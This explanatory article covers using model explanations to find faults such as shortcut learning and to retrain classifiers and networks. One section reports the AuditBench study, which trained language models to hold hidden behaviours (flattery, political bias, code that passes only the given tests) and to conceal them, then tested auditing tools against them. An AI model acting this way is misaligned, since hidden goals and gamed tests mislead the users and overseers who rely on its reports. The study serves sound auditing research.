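# Using model explanations to retrain and improve models, and comparing explanations across model versions

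## The steps from an explanation to a retrained model

An explanation of a machine-learning model is any output that describes how the model reached a prediction or how it works in general. People often use explanations to decide whether to trust a model, but developers can also use them to fix it. If an explanation shows that the model relies on the wrong evidence, the developer can change the data or the training, retrain the model, and check whether it improved. Researchers have done this since at least 2009, first with small programs that sorted email into folders, and more recently with image classifiers and language models.

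Developers usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on held-out data, which they set aside before training. If the held-out data have the same quirks as the training data, a model that has learned the quirks will still score well. The standard example comes from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to internet discussion groups. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, which got 94% of the held-out posts right. Explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. O'Reilly's introduction *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* reports a similar pattern in the held-out posts,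 where the word appeared in almost a fifth of them but only twice under Christianity.

### The vocabulary

A local explanation explains one prediction, for instance by listing the words that pushed a particular post towards "atheism". A global explanation describes the whole model, for instance by listing the words that carry the most weight across all posts. Most work on repairing text models uses feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its importance to a prediction. In the newsgroups classifier, for example, "Posting" gets a high score.

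Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, also describe explanations that consist of influential training examples, rules that summarise the model's logic, or scores on concepts that a person can name. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) uses training examples to explain a language model's replies. In one case, a user wants to look professional for a job interview at a coffee shop, and the model suggests soft leggings or high-rise jeans. The explanation for this poor reply is a piece of the training data.

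A bug is a flaw in the data or training, such as spam messages labelled as ordinary mail, that makes a model predict wrongly or learn a misleading association. Many bugs involve a shortcut (also called a spurious correlation), a cue such as "Posting" that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task.

A rationale is the evidence that a person marks as what the model should use. For example, a reader of the newsgroups might underline "gospel" and "resurrection". Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with such a rationale, and fidelity is how well it reflects what the prediction really depends on. An explanation that highlights "gospel" is plausible, but its fidelity is low if deleting "gospel" leaves the prediction unchanged. An explanation that highlights "Posting" is implausible to a reader but may have high fidelity, which would make it more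 useful to a developer looking for bugs.

A hyper-parameter is a setting that the developer chooses and training doesn't change, such as the number of decision trees in a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many trees). A model version is one trained state of a model, so retraining the newsgroups classifier without the word "Posting" produces a new version.

### Three steps, and one more

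*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies in which people used explanations to repair natural language processing (NLP) models, which work with text. In the workflow common to these studies, the developer shows explanations to people, the people give feedback, and the developer uses the feedback to update the model. A team can go through these steps once or many times. The feedback can come from people other than the developers. For a model that sorts medical records, for example, the developers would probably have to ask doctors.

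The feedback people can give depends on the explanation they see. In most of the text-classification studies, they marked words as relevant or irrelevant. In other studies, they could adjust word scores, correct labels, reject features inside a neural network, or write out how they would have reasoned about a case.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni sort the updates by what the developer changes. One option is to directly change the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. This works when the model is simple enough for a person to read. Teso and colleagues describe EluciDebug, an e-mail sorter that let users see and adjust how much weight each word carried towards "work" or "personal". The change takes effect without retraining, though it can be arbitrary. In one study that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite, the researchers raised a word's weight by 20% for the class a user had linked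 it with and cut it by 20% for the other class. This worked well, but nobody showed that 20% was the best figure.

The developer can instead change the training data and retrain, by correcting labels, deleting misleading words or adding new examples. This works with any model because only the data change. The developer can also change the training process, commonly by adding a penalty for explanations that disagree with a person's rationale. Another way is to switch off the internal features that people have judged irrelevant and retrain the model on the remaining features. By 2022, penalties and similar additions to the training objective were the most popular choice in the wider field. They account for ten of the 22 entries in Teso and colleagues' catalogue of methods, while six entries change the data. Popularity is weak evidence of quality, however. In 2021, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni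 knew of no study that tested which technique suits which task or type of model.

The workflow ends with the update, but someone still has to compare the new version with the old one, which the survey treats as good practice rather than as a step. According to the survey, when people fix a model one prediction at a time, each fix can look sensible while the model as a whole gets worse, and a later update can undo the benefit of an earlier one. People's impressions are a poor guide to whether the model has improved. In one experiment the survey cites, giving feedback lowered people's trust in a system and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the system had improved. In another, some participants expected the model to have improved by the end of the session even if they had given no feedback.

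The choice of measurement can determine which version of the model looks better. Most of the studies in the survey compared a performance score before and after the repair, or compared several variants of the same method. If the held-out data contain the shortcut, the score will favour the version that uses it. The newsgroups experiment shows how large this effect can be.

### Crowd workers repair a text classifier

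Ribeiro and colleagues produced their explanations with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which treats the classifier as a black box and watches how its output changes when words disappear. To explain the prediction for one post, LIME makes many copies of the post, deletes a random selection of words from each, and records the probability that the classifier gives for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to these results. If f(z) is the classifier's output for a copy z, z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which words the copy still contains, and g(z′) = w · z′ is the linear model, LIME looks for the weights w that minimise

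Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where π(z) is larger for copies that stay close to the original post. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short. The surviving weights are the attribution: a large one means that, for posts much like this one, the word moves the prediction a lot. They don't describe the classifier's behaviour in general, and a word that matters for one post may not matter for another.

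Nobody can read an explanation for every post, so Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure for choosing which ones to show. It scores each word's overall importance using the word's weights across all explanations. It then picks posts one at a time, each time choosing the post whose explanation adds the most total importance from words not yet covered. They called this submodular pick and compared it with picking posts at random.

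To measure the repair, Ribeiro and colleagues needed data without the newsgroup quirks, so they collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity from the DMOZ web directory and human-curated lists. The classifier with 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts scored 57.3% on these pages, where guessing would give 50%. A second version, trained on data from which many of the misleading features had been removed by hand, scored 88.6% on the held-out posts and 69.0% on the web pages. A developer who compared the two versions by held-out accuracy alone would have chosen the one that did worse on the web pages.

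The repair started from the worse version. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers without expertise in machine learning on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw ten posts with up to ten highlighted words each and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The workers didn't know that the web pages existed. In the first round, ten workers marked words, and the researchers trained one new classifier per worker after deleting that worker's choices from the data. Five new workers then examined each classifier's explanations, which led to 50 new classifiers, and a last round led to 250.

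Accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds, and rose more with submodular pick than with random pick. Ribeiro and colleagues plotted these results without stating the figures. In a student seminar report, *Interpreting Machine Learning Models via Local Linear Approximations*, Grassal (2018) reads the plot as an average gain of 20% after three rounds. This is a rough reading from a weak source, and it is unclear whether the 20% is in percentage points, which would put the final classifiers near 77%, or a relative gain, which would put them near 69%, level with the hand-cleaned version.

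The other figures are more certain. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so repairing a classifier took just under 11 minutes of human time. Workers removed an average of 200 words along each path with submodular pick and 157 with random pick. They also agreed fairly well on which words to remove. Of the 200 words, at least half of the workers had chosen 174, and all of them had chosen 68.

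### What such an experiment can establish

This result is only partial evidence that explanations improve models, because that conclusion combines three claims: that the explanation revealed a real fault, that the change removed it, and that the repair needed the explanation. Each claim needs different evidence, and the newsgroups experiment supports some better than others.

There is good evidence that the fault is real. Anyone can count how often "Posting" occurs in each class, and the counts match the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME's fidelity on models restricted to at most ten features per input, so that they knew in advance which features mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. LIME's explanations are still noisy, however. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) found that they vary with the random sample of altered copies and with how close those copies are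 to the original, even when the model being explained is accurate. The workers could not check for this noise because they judged words by their meaning. A worker who strikes out "Host" has judged it implausible as evidence about religion, but cannot tell whether the classifier depended on it, which is a question of fidelity.

Deleting a word stops the next version from using it but may not remove the fault, because other words may carry the same information. When Ribeiro and colleagues looked at data without the headers, the classifier used the names of prolific posters instead, which is no better. Repeating the round helps because the second group of workers sees explanations of the new version and can catch the substitutes. The gain on the web pages is good evidence that the repair reduced the reliance on shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the reliance ended.

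The same difficulty appears in models designed for inspection. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) study image classifiers that first score a set of nameable concepts and then predict the label from those scores. An expert on birds can look through the concepts and delete background ones such as "beach" or "grass". Enouen and Galhotra explain that deletion may fail because the remaining concepts partly encode the background, or because the model relied on the background so heavily that it performs badly without it. They therefore retrain the model after the deletion, on data that they reweight and alter so that the deleted concepts no longer predict the label. In their tests, this raised accuracy on the worst-classified group of images by up to 26% over the original model.

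The newsgroups experiment offers almost no evidence on whether the repair needed the explanation. Both groups of workers saw LIME explanations and differed only in which posts they saw. No group spent the same 11 minutes reading posts without highlighted words and crossing out whatever looked irrelevant. The shortcuts were also easy to spot. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report a criticism by Lakkaraju and colleagues that studies of this kind often use bugs that simple text clean-up would remove, such as stray punctuation or people's names. Ribeiro and colleagues, however, cite an earlier study in which participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroups data and still missed the problem. This is some evidence that the explanations helped, but the earlier study had different participants and a different task.

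A direct test must give people the same task with and without the explanation, as the controlled trials do. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses this design. Participants demonstrate to a robot what it should have done under three conditions: with no feedback from the robot, after watching how it behaves, and after reading a sentence that names the feature it is uncertain about. The second condition matters most, because people who watch a robot go wrong may work out what to correct without any explanation.

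## Finding a fault with an explanation

The crowd workers in the newsgroups experiment each read ten posts and crossed out words that had nothing to do with religion. Most faults take more work to find. A developer with thousands of images has to decide which ones to inspect, notice something odd in the explanations, and check whether the model depends on it.

### From an odd heatmap to a test

Developers need to look at the model's correct predictions as well as its mistakes, because a shortcut mostly produces correct answers on the available data.

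Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut in this way. They studied two image classifiers, a deep neural network and an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. To explain the predictions, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output and passes it backwards through the layers, dividing it among the units that contributed to it, until every pixel p has a share R_p. The shares add up to the output:

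Σ R_p = f(x)

Heatmaps of the shares highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner of the picture for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag in that corner naming their source.

The researchers suspected that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. If it did, cutting the tag out should weaken the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto another picture should create one. Cutting out the tag clearly weakened the classifier's decision but hardly affected the neural network's, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

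Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an explanation is only useful for debugging if it leads to a claim that a test could prove wrong, such as "removing the tag will lower the horse score." They think many heatmaps lead only to descriptions of an output, such as "the heatmap is bright in the corner."

Lee and colleagues have a different complaint about sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active features, many of which people can name. A developer can test such a feature by changing its strength, but the results are often hard to interpret. Changing one feature may affect several behaviours, the same change may work on some inputs and fail on similar ones, and several features may seem to cause the same behaviour. In one case they cite, a feature for refusing requests, found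 in chat data, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

A failed test is still useful because it suggests what to try next. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes diagnosis as a loop in which the developer runs an explanation method, forms a hypothesis about what is broken, and runs the method again with settings chosen to test it. Most of the experiments below instead show people a fixed set of explanations, which probably makes explanations look less useful than they could be.

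### Searching a whole dataset with SpRAy

Nobody can look through thousands of heatmaps carefully. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps so that a person only has to look at each group. It works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class, for example every horse.
2. Measure how similar each heatmap is to every other, and keep the links between similar ones. This gives a network of heatmaps, with a matrix W that holds the strength of each link.
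3. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from W. In the basic version this is L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's total link strength. If the heatmaps fall into k groups with no links between them, exactly k eigenvalues are zero. If there are a few weak links, k eigenvalues are close to zero and a visible gap (an "eigengap") separates them from the rest. A large gap therefore suggests that the model has several distinct ways of recognising the class.
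4. Cluster the heatmaps using the matching eigenvectors, and plot them in two dimensions. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method to larger datasets by feeding the eigenvectors directly into the plotting algorithm.
5. Look at examples from each cluster and decide whether the model is using sensible evidence.

The first four steps are automatic. For the horse photographs, they produced four clusters. In one, the Fisher vector classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, it relied on the source tag, with portrait pictures in one cluster and landscape pictures in the other.

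SpRAy also found a fault in how the neural network recognised aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps of all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by hand. The eigenvalues for the aeroplane class had large gaps, and in one of the clusters, the network relied on the borders of the image. The network only accepts square pictures, so the software had padded the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. When the researchers padded the pictures differently, the network's output changed strongly. This is good evidence that explanations can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected, though we can't tell from a single case how many others SpRAy missed.

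A tag in the corner and a strip along the border are easy for SpRAy to find, since they stay in roughly the same place and produce similar heatmaps. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy under harder conditions, with little data and a shortcut present in nearly all of it. They wanted to use it to label images by whether they contained the shortcut, because many repair methods need these labels and normally have them supplied. They report that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with severe imbalance. The imbalance is a serious problem because a repair most needs the few images that break the pattern, and these may be too few to form a cluster. Even so, repair procedures such as Reveal to Revise begin with a search for unusual groups of explanations.

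### Tests with planted bugs

To measure how often explanations reveal a fault, researchers need models whose faults they already know. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers and checked whether feature attributions reflected them.

To create the shortcut, the researchers pasted every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier scored 97% on backgrounds with no animals in them, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. Most of the 15 attribution methods tested did highlight the background. The researchers compared each method's heatmaps with an ideal heatmap that covers only the background, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored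 below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 on a looser standard, which compares each heatmap with what the same method highlights when there is no animal in the picture.

They did much worse on the other bugs:

- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. An image's heatmap looked almost the same whether the model had trained on the right or the wrong label for it, with SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99.
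- **Damaged weights.** The researchers reset a trained network's weights to random values, starting from the top layer. Several methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced nearly unchanged heatmaps after the top layers had lost everything they had learned.
- **Wrong kind of input.** Pictures of clothing produced similar-looking heatmaps in a model trained on clothing and in one trained on handwritten digits. For plain gradients the SSIM was 0.70, but the rankings of the pixels had almost no correlation (0.001). A developer who judged by eye would have seen a similarity that wasn't there in the numbers.

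Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. With gradient heatmaps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on the background. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, also gave medians of 4 and 2. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both models.

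Participants easily rejected the models with the other bugs, but they did so because the predicted breeds were wrong. Explanations matter most when the predictions look right, which is when participants were least sure. Most of them said that the shortcut model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet some recommended it anyway. Participants also knew what dogs look like, and a tester who couldn't spot a wrong prediction might rely more on the heatmaps. This study doesn't show whether that would work well.

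### Known and unknown shortcuts

In the bird and dog test, the researchers knew that the background was the fault and measured whether the heatmaps covered it. A developer usually doesn't know the fault in advance. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines how much difference this knowledge makes.

They planted three shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. Each shortcut marked one class j. To confirm that a model used the shortcut, they took images that it did not assign to j, added the signal, and measured how often the prediction changed to j:

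score = P( f(x with signal) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

A model counted as a shortcut model if its score was above 0.85 and as a clean model if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

For tagged images, the shortcut models' heatmaps matched an ideal heatmap of the tag with SSIM between 0.47 and 0.88, depending on the method and dataset. The clean models' heatmaps for the same images scored almost as high, between 0.41 and 0.81, even though those models ignored the tag. With plain gradients on the dog pictures, the clean model's heatmap matched the tag slightly better (0.76) than the shortcut model's did (0.71). A bright spot on a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, and a developer still needs to remove the tag and check whether the model's output changes.

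Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unknown shortcut by explaining images without the tag and comparing the heatmaps from shortcut models with those from clean ones. For three of the four methods, the heatmaps differed, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. They still concluded that the heatmaps gave no reliable warning. A developer has no clean model to compare with, and a difference in the heatmap of an untagged hand wouldn't show that the model relies on a tag.

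This is a hard case, since no heatmap can highlight something that isn't in the picture. But developers often have the training data, which contain the shortcut. SpRAy found the aeroplane padding because it analysed all the images, including the affected ones. Even with the right images, however, the developer has to recognise the shortcut. All the attribution methods worked poorly on the blur, which has no clear shape to notice.

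Two other kinds of explanation did no better when the user had no hint of the fault. TCAV measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them and gave no false positives on clean models, but it missed the blur. A user who doesn't think of hospital tags also won't test for them with TCAV. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on a prediction. They ranked tagged training images highly when the test image had a tag, so they too depend on the user choosing the right test image.

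The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Some were told about possible shortcuts and others were not. The median recommendations, on the same five-point scale, were:

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
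| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues stress that only the people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. The table also shows a weaker effect in the people without a warning, whose median for the shortcut model was 3 with any explanation and 4 without one. The explanations made them hesitate, which might lead a careful developer to investigate further but would not stop anyone from deploying the model. Influence functions had the same effect on the clean model, so hesitation after seeing them was not evidence of a fault.

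*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown shortcuts, and holds that some types may be effective.

Rachum and colleagues describe a more favourable result from an experiment by Olson and colleagues (2021) with an agent that plays Space Invaders, an arcade game in which the player moves a ship and shoots at aliens. The researchers had hidden the ship's position from the agent. When non-experts saw counterfactual states, which are altered game screens on which the agent would have acted differently, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%.

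This effect is much larger than in either image study, plausibly for three reasons. A counterfactual state shows a change in the input and the resulting change in the action, so it works like a small experiment. People were asked to identify a flaw, which is a more direct question than whether to recommend a model. The flaw was also fairly visible, since more than half of the people found it without the explanation. The result covers one agent with one flaw, so it shows that explanations can help people find a fault, but not how often they do.

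### Language models: explaining or just asking

Asking a language model questions is an easy alternative to using explanations. In ALMANACS, an early test from 2023, a language model had to predict another model's behaviour with the help of various explanations. According to Rachum and colleagues, no explanation method led to better predictions than having no explanation.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed fields like the car's colour and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to give the true reason for their decisions, a third learned to give a false reason that named other fields, and a third weren't trained to give reasons.

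An investigating language model saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest. In some runs it also received the output of one tool, computed on the same ten cases, so that no method had more examples than another. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much such a tool can add. Let D be the ten cases, V the model's own stated reasons, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. The best achievable accuracy rises by at most

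√( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

where I is the information that W gives about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. If the stated reasons already reveal the rule, this is zero, and even a perfect tool adds nothing. The average accuracies, in per cent and with margins of about 2 points either way, were:

| Added to the ten cases | Models with no stated reasons | Models with true reasons | Models with false reasons |
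|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

RelP is an attribution method that uses rules from LRP, and circuit tracing maps how internal features affect one another. Asking the models worked best when they gave true reasons. When they gave false reasons or none, the two attribution methods helped by about 3 to 5 points, and the other tools didn't help.

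To find out why, Zhong and colleagues measured what determined the scores each tool gave to the fields, for some of the models. Whether the hidden rule used a field accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% for gradients, but at most 2% for the other tools. Scores from several of those other tools depended mainly on which field was being scored. A feature for "colour" can be active because the input mentions a colour, even if the decision ignores it.

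The investigator in Pando knew that the answer lay among ten fields. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave their investigator no such hint. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about its behaviour each time.

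The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tools, which used no internal information, had a helper model write many varied prompts and returned the answers in bulk. They raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did less well. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, and steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have.

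Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools on their own, giving their output to the same small model in a single prompt and asking for ten guesses. Some tools that did well on this test failed to help the investigator, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that the investigator often ignored its tools. It never used the option to have the model continue plain text outside the chat format in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Noisy tools also distracted it from questions that would have worked. Sometimes it had the evidence but didn't recognize what it meant. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

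Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may narrow with more capable investigators. For now, it is a reason to distrust any claim that an explanation method finds faults if nobody has tested the method with investigators who don't already know the answer.

### When explanations are worth using

Explanations are most reliable for confirming a specific suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues advise developers who suspect that a model uses a visible shortcut to generate explanations for inputs that contain the shortcut, and for the class that the shortcut predicts. A heatmap for an image without the shortcut, or for the wrong class, may not reveal the shortcut even if the model relies on it.

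Explanations can also narrow a search. One of the AuditBench models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With one variant of this model, the investigator found the bias in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight of 16 using the sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. The investigator then asked about AI policy until the bias showed. Still, two of the bulk-prompting tools led to the answer in 15 of 16 runs, so a developer who can easily question a model should probably try that first.

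Explanations help more when examples are scarce. In Pando, RelP's lead on the models that gave no reasons or false ones grew to about 10 points when only three decisions were available instead of ten, and it shrank with more examples. Prior knowledge can substitute for an explanation. A simple program that assumed the hidden rule was a decision tree, and had no access to the model's internals, scored 78.5% on the models that gave false reasons, nearly the same as RelP.

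How much a tool helps in finding a fault also depends on how the fault got into the model. In AuditBench, tools that use internal information raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with the same tools than with chat alone. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one whose fault arose by accident, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

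## Choosing hyper-parameters and architecture from what an explanation shows

A developer who has found a fault still has to decide what to change. They can change a hyper-parameter, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's parameters), or the architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of a network's layers. In the classic example, from 2013, the explanation was unusual in showing quite directly which settings needed changing.

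### Repairing the first layers of an image network

Krizhevsky and colleagues used a neural network to win the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The network's first layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a simple pattern such as an edge. The filters were 11×11 pixels and moved 4 pixels at a time, a distance called the stride.

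Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see what the features in each layer respond to. First-layer filters act on pixels, so anyone can display them as small pictures. For the later layers, Zeiler and Fergus built a "deconvnet", which works backwards from a feature to the image:

1. Run an image through the network, choose one activation of the feature, and set all other activations in that layer to zero.
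2. Undo the pooling, a step in which the network keeps only the largest value in each small region. The deconvnet records where each of these values came from and puts it back there.
3. Set negative values to zero, as the network itself does.
4. Apply the layer's filters in reverse.
5. Repeat for each layer below until reaching the pixels.

The result is a picture of the structure in the image that activated the feature.

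The pictures of Krizhevsky's network showed two faults. The first-layer filters responded to very fine and very coarse patterns but to little in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing, the false patterns that appear when something is sampled too coarsely, such as the ripples in a striped shirt on television. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4, since the stride determines how coarsely the layer samples the image. They reduced the stride to 2, shrank the filters to 7×7, and retrained the network. The aliasing disappeared and the first-layer filters became more distinctive.

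The error also fell. In the table, top-1 error is the percentage of validation images for which the network's top prediction was wrong, and top-5 error is the percentage for which all of its top five predictions were wrong.

| Network | First-layer filters | First-layer stride | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krizhevsky's design, retrained by Zeiler and Fergus | 11×11 | 4 | 40.5 | 18.1 |
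| Revised design | 7×7 | 2 | 38.4 | 16.5 |
| Revised design with wider middle layers | 7×7 | 2 | 37.5 | 16.0 |

The first-layer changes may not account for the whole 2.1-point drop in top-1 error. The revised network also had a stride of 2 in its second layer and denser connections in layers 3 to 5. Zeiler and Fergus also limited the size of the filter weights after seeing that a few first-layer filters dominated the rest. They did not test these changes separately.

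An ordinary search could probably have found the same settings. Trying filter sizes of 7, 9 and 11 with strides of 2, 3 and 4 takes nine training runs, and at about 12 days per run, the search would have taken about 108 days on one graphics card. The visualisation probably saved a good deal of time, although Zeiler and Fergus do not report how many settings they tried. They reduced top-1 error by another 0.9 points without the visualisation, by widening the middle layers as part of a plain comparison of layer sizes (last row of the table).

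*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) points out that interpreting pictures of this kind is subjective and usually rests on visual inspection by the people who invented the method. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the deconvnet fails to produce sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of a network without pooling. A developer who removes the pooling might therefore get worse pictures from a network that is just as good.

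### One symptom, many causes

Aliasing was a helpful symptom because it has few possible causes, and the theory of sampling tells the developer which way to change the stride. The aeroplane classifier that relied on the borders of the image was a similar case, since the borders came from one known step, the padding. Most symptoms are less specific. Suppose that a heatmap shows a bird classifier relying on the sky. There are several possible causes, each with a different remedy:

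| Possible cause | What to change | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the training birds have sky behind them | The training data | Count the backgrounds in each class |
| The images are too small to show the birds' details | The input resolution | Train on larger copies of the same images |
| The model can fit accidental patterns too easily | The regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data | Retrain with several strengths |
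| Training stopped too early or went on too long | The number of training steps | Compare versions saved at different points |

The heatmap could look the same in all four cases. The causes can also combine. Larger images may make the birds' details visible, but if the sky still predicts the label perfectly, the new version may keep using it. In that case the developer would do better to repair the data.

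Researchers can learn what each setting does by varying it and looking at the resulting heatmaps. *An approach based on class activation maps* (2025) does this for data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as flipped or rotated ones. Such a study starts from a known setting and observes its effect on the heatmaps, whereas a developer has to infer the setting from the heatmaps, and several settings may fit.

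A proposed change is therefore a hypothesis that the developer has to test by retraining. *EvalRx* (2026) applies this principle in an automated system for diagnosing and repairing models. The system accepts a diagnosis only if it has statistical support. It then compares the repaired model with the original and keeps the repair only if the faulty behaviour improves without unacceptable damage to the model's other behaviour.

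### Making the step routine

Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues (2019), in *explAiner*, proposed to make explanation-based refinement part of everyday development. They built a plug-in for TensorBoard, a tool for monitoring the training of neural networks. The plug-in is based on a general scheme in which an "explainer" takes one or more model versions ("states") and produces either an explanation or a transition function

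f: MS_x → MS_y

which changes state x into state y. An explainer that takes two states can compare them, so a developer can check whether a change had the intended effect.

In their example, a network misreads a handwritten seven. Two kinds of heatmap show which pixels it relied on, and the plug-in recommends convolutional layers, which slide filters across the image. After the change, the network reads the digit correctly and the heatmaps cover the relevant strokes. But the heatmaps probably weren't needed. The plug-in bases its recommendations on earlier findings and on rules of thumb about the architecture and the task, and convolutional layers are a standard textbook choice for images.

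Spinner and colleagues also imagine a researcher whose self-driving-car model fails whenever birds are visible in the sky. The explanation identifies the fault, but the researcher still has to find the remedy by trying several changes to the architecture and parameters that the system suggests and comparing the results.

Nine people tried the plug-in in sessions of about an hour. They liked it overall, though some distrusted the explanations and some doubted that software could recommend refinements well enough. The study collected opinions and did not measure whether anyone's model improved.

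Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in their review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, argue that most methods explain only a model's output. They want explanations for six parts of the work: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the output, the quality of the model, and the way results reach the user. This could help when a symptom is ambiguous. For example, a record of the learning process may show that training went on too long, which a heatmap alone can't show. They also list 112 questions that users might ask and propose a language-model agent that would run the explanation tools and explain the results in plain words. Their main aim is to help people understand and trust an analysis, rather than to choose the next setting.

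### Agents that change the settings

Several recent systems let a language model choose the settings, but most work from training metrics rather than explanations. In *Language-Guided Tuning* (2025), agents read the latest metrics and choose a type of data augmentation, or a new loss function and optimiser. *Small LLMs with Expert Blocks Are Good Enough for Hyperparamter Tuning* (2025) gives a small language model a summary of the training logs. *AI Training Manager* (2026) describes a system that changes settings during a run. The system greatly reduced overfitting in a small language model, but the baseline was a fixed recipe that the researchers designed to overfit. They present the result as a demonstration of feasibility and do not claim to beat specialised methods.

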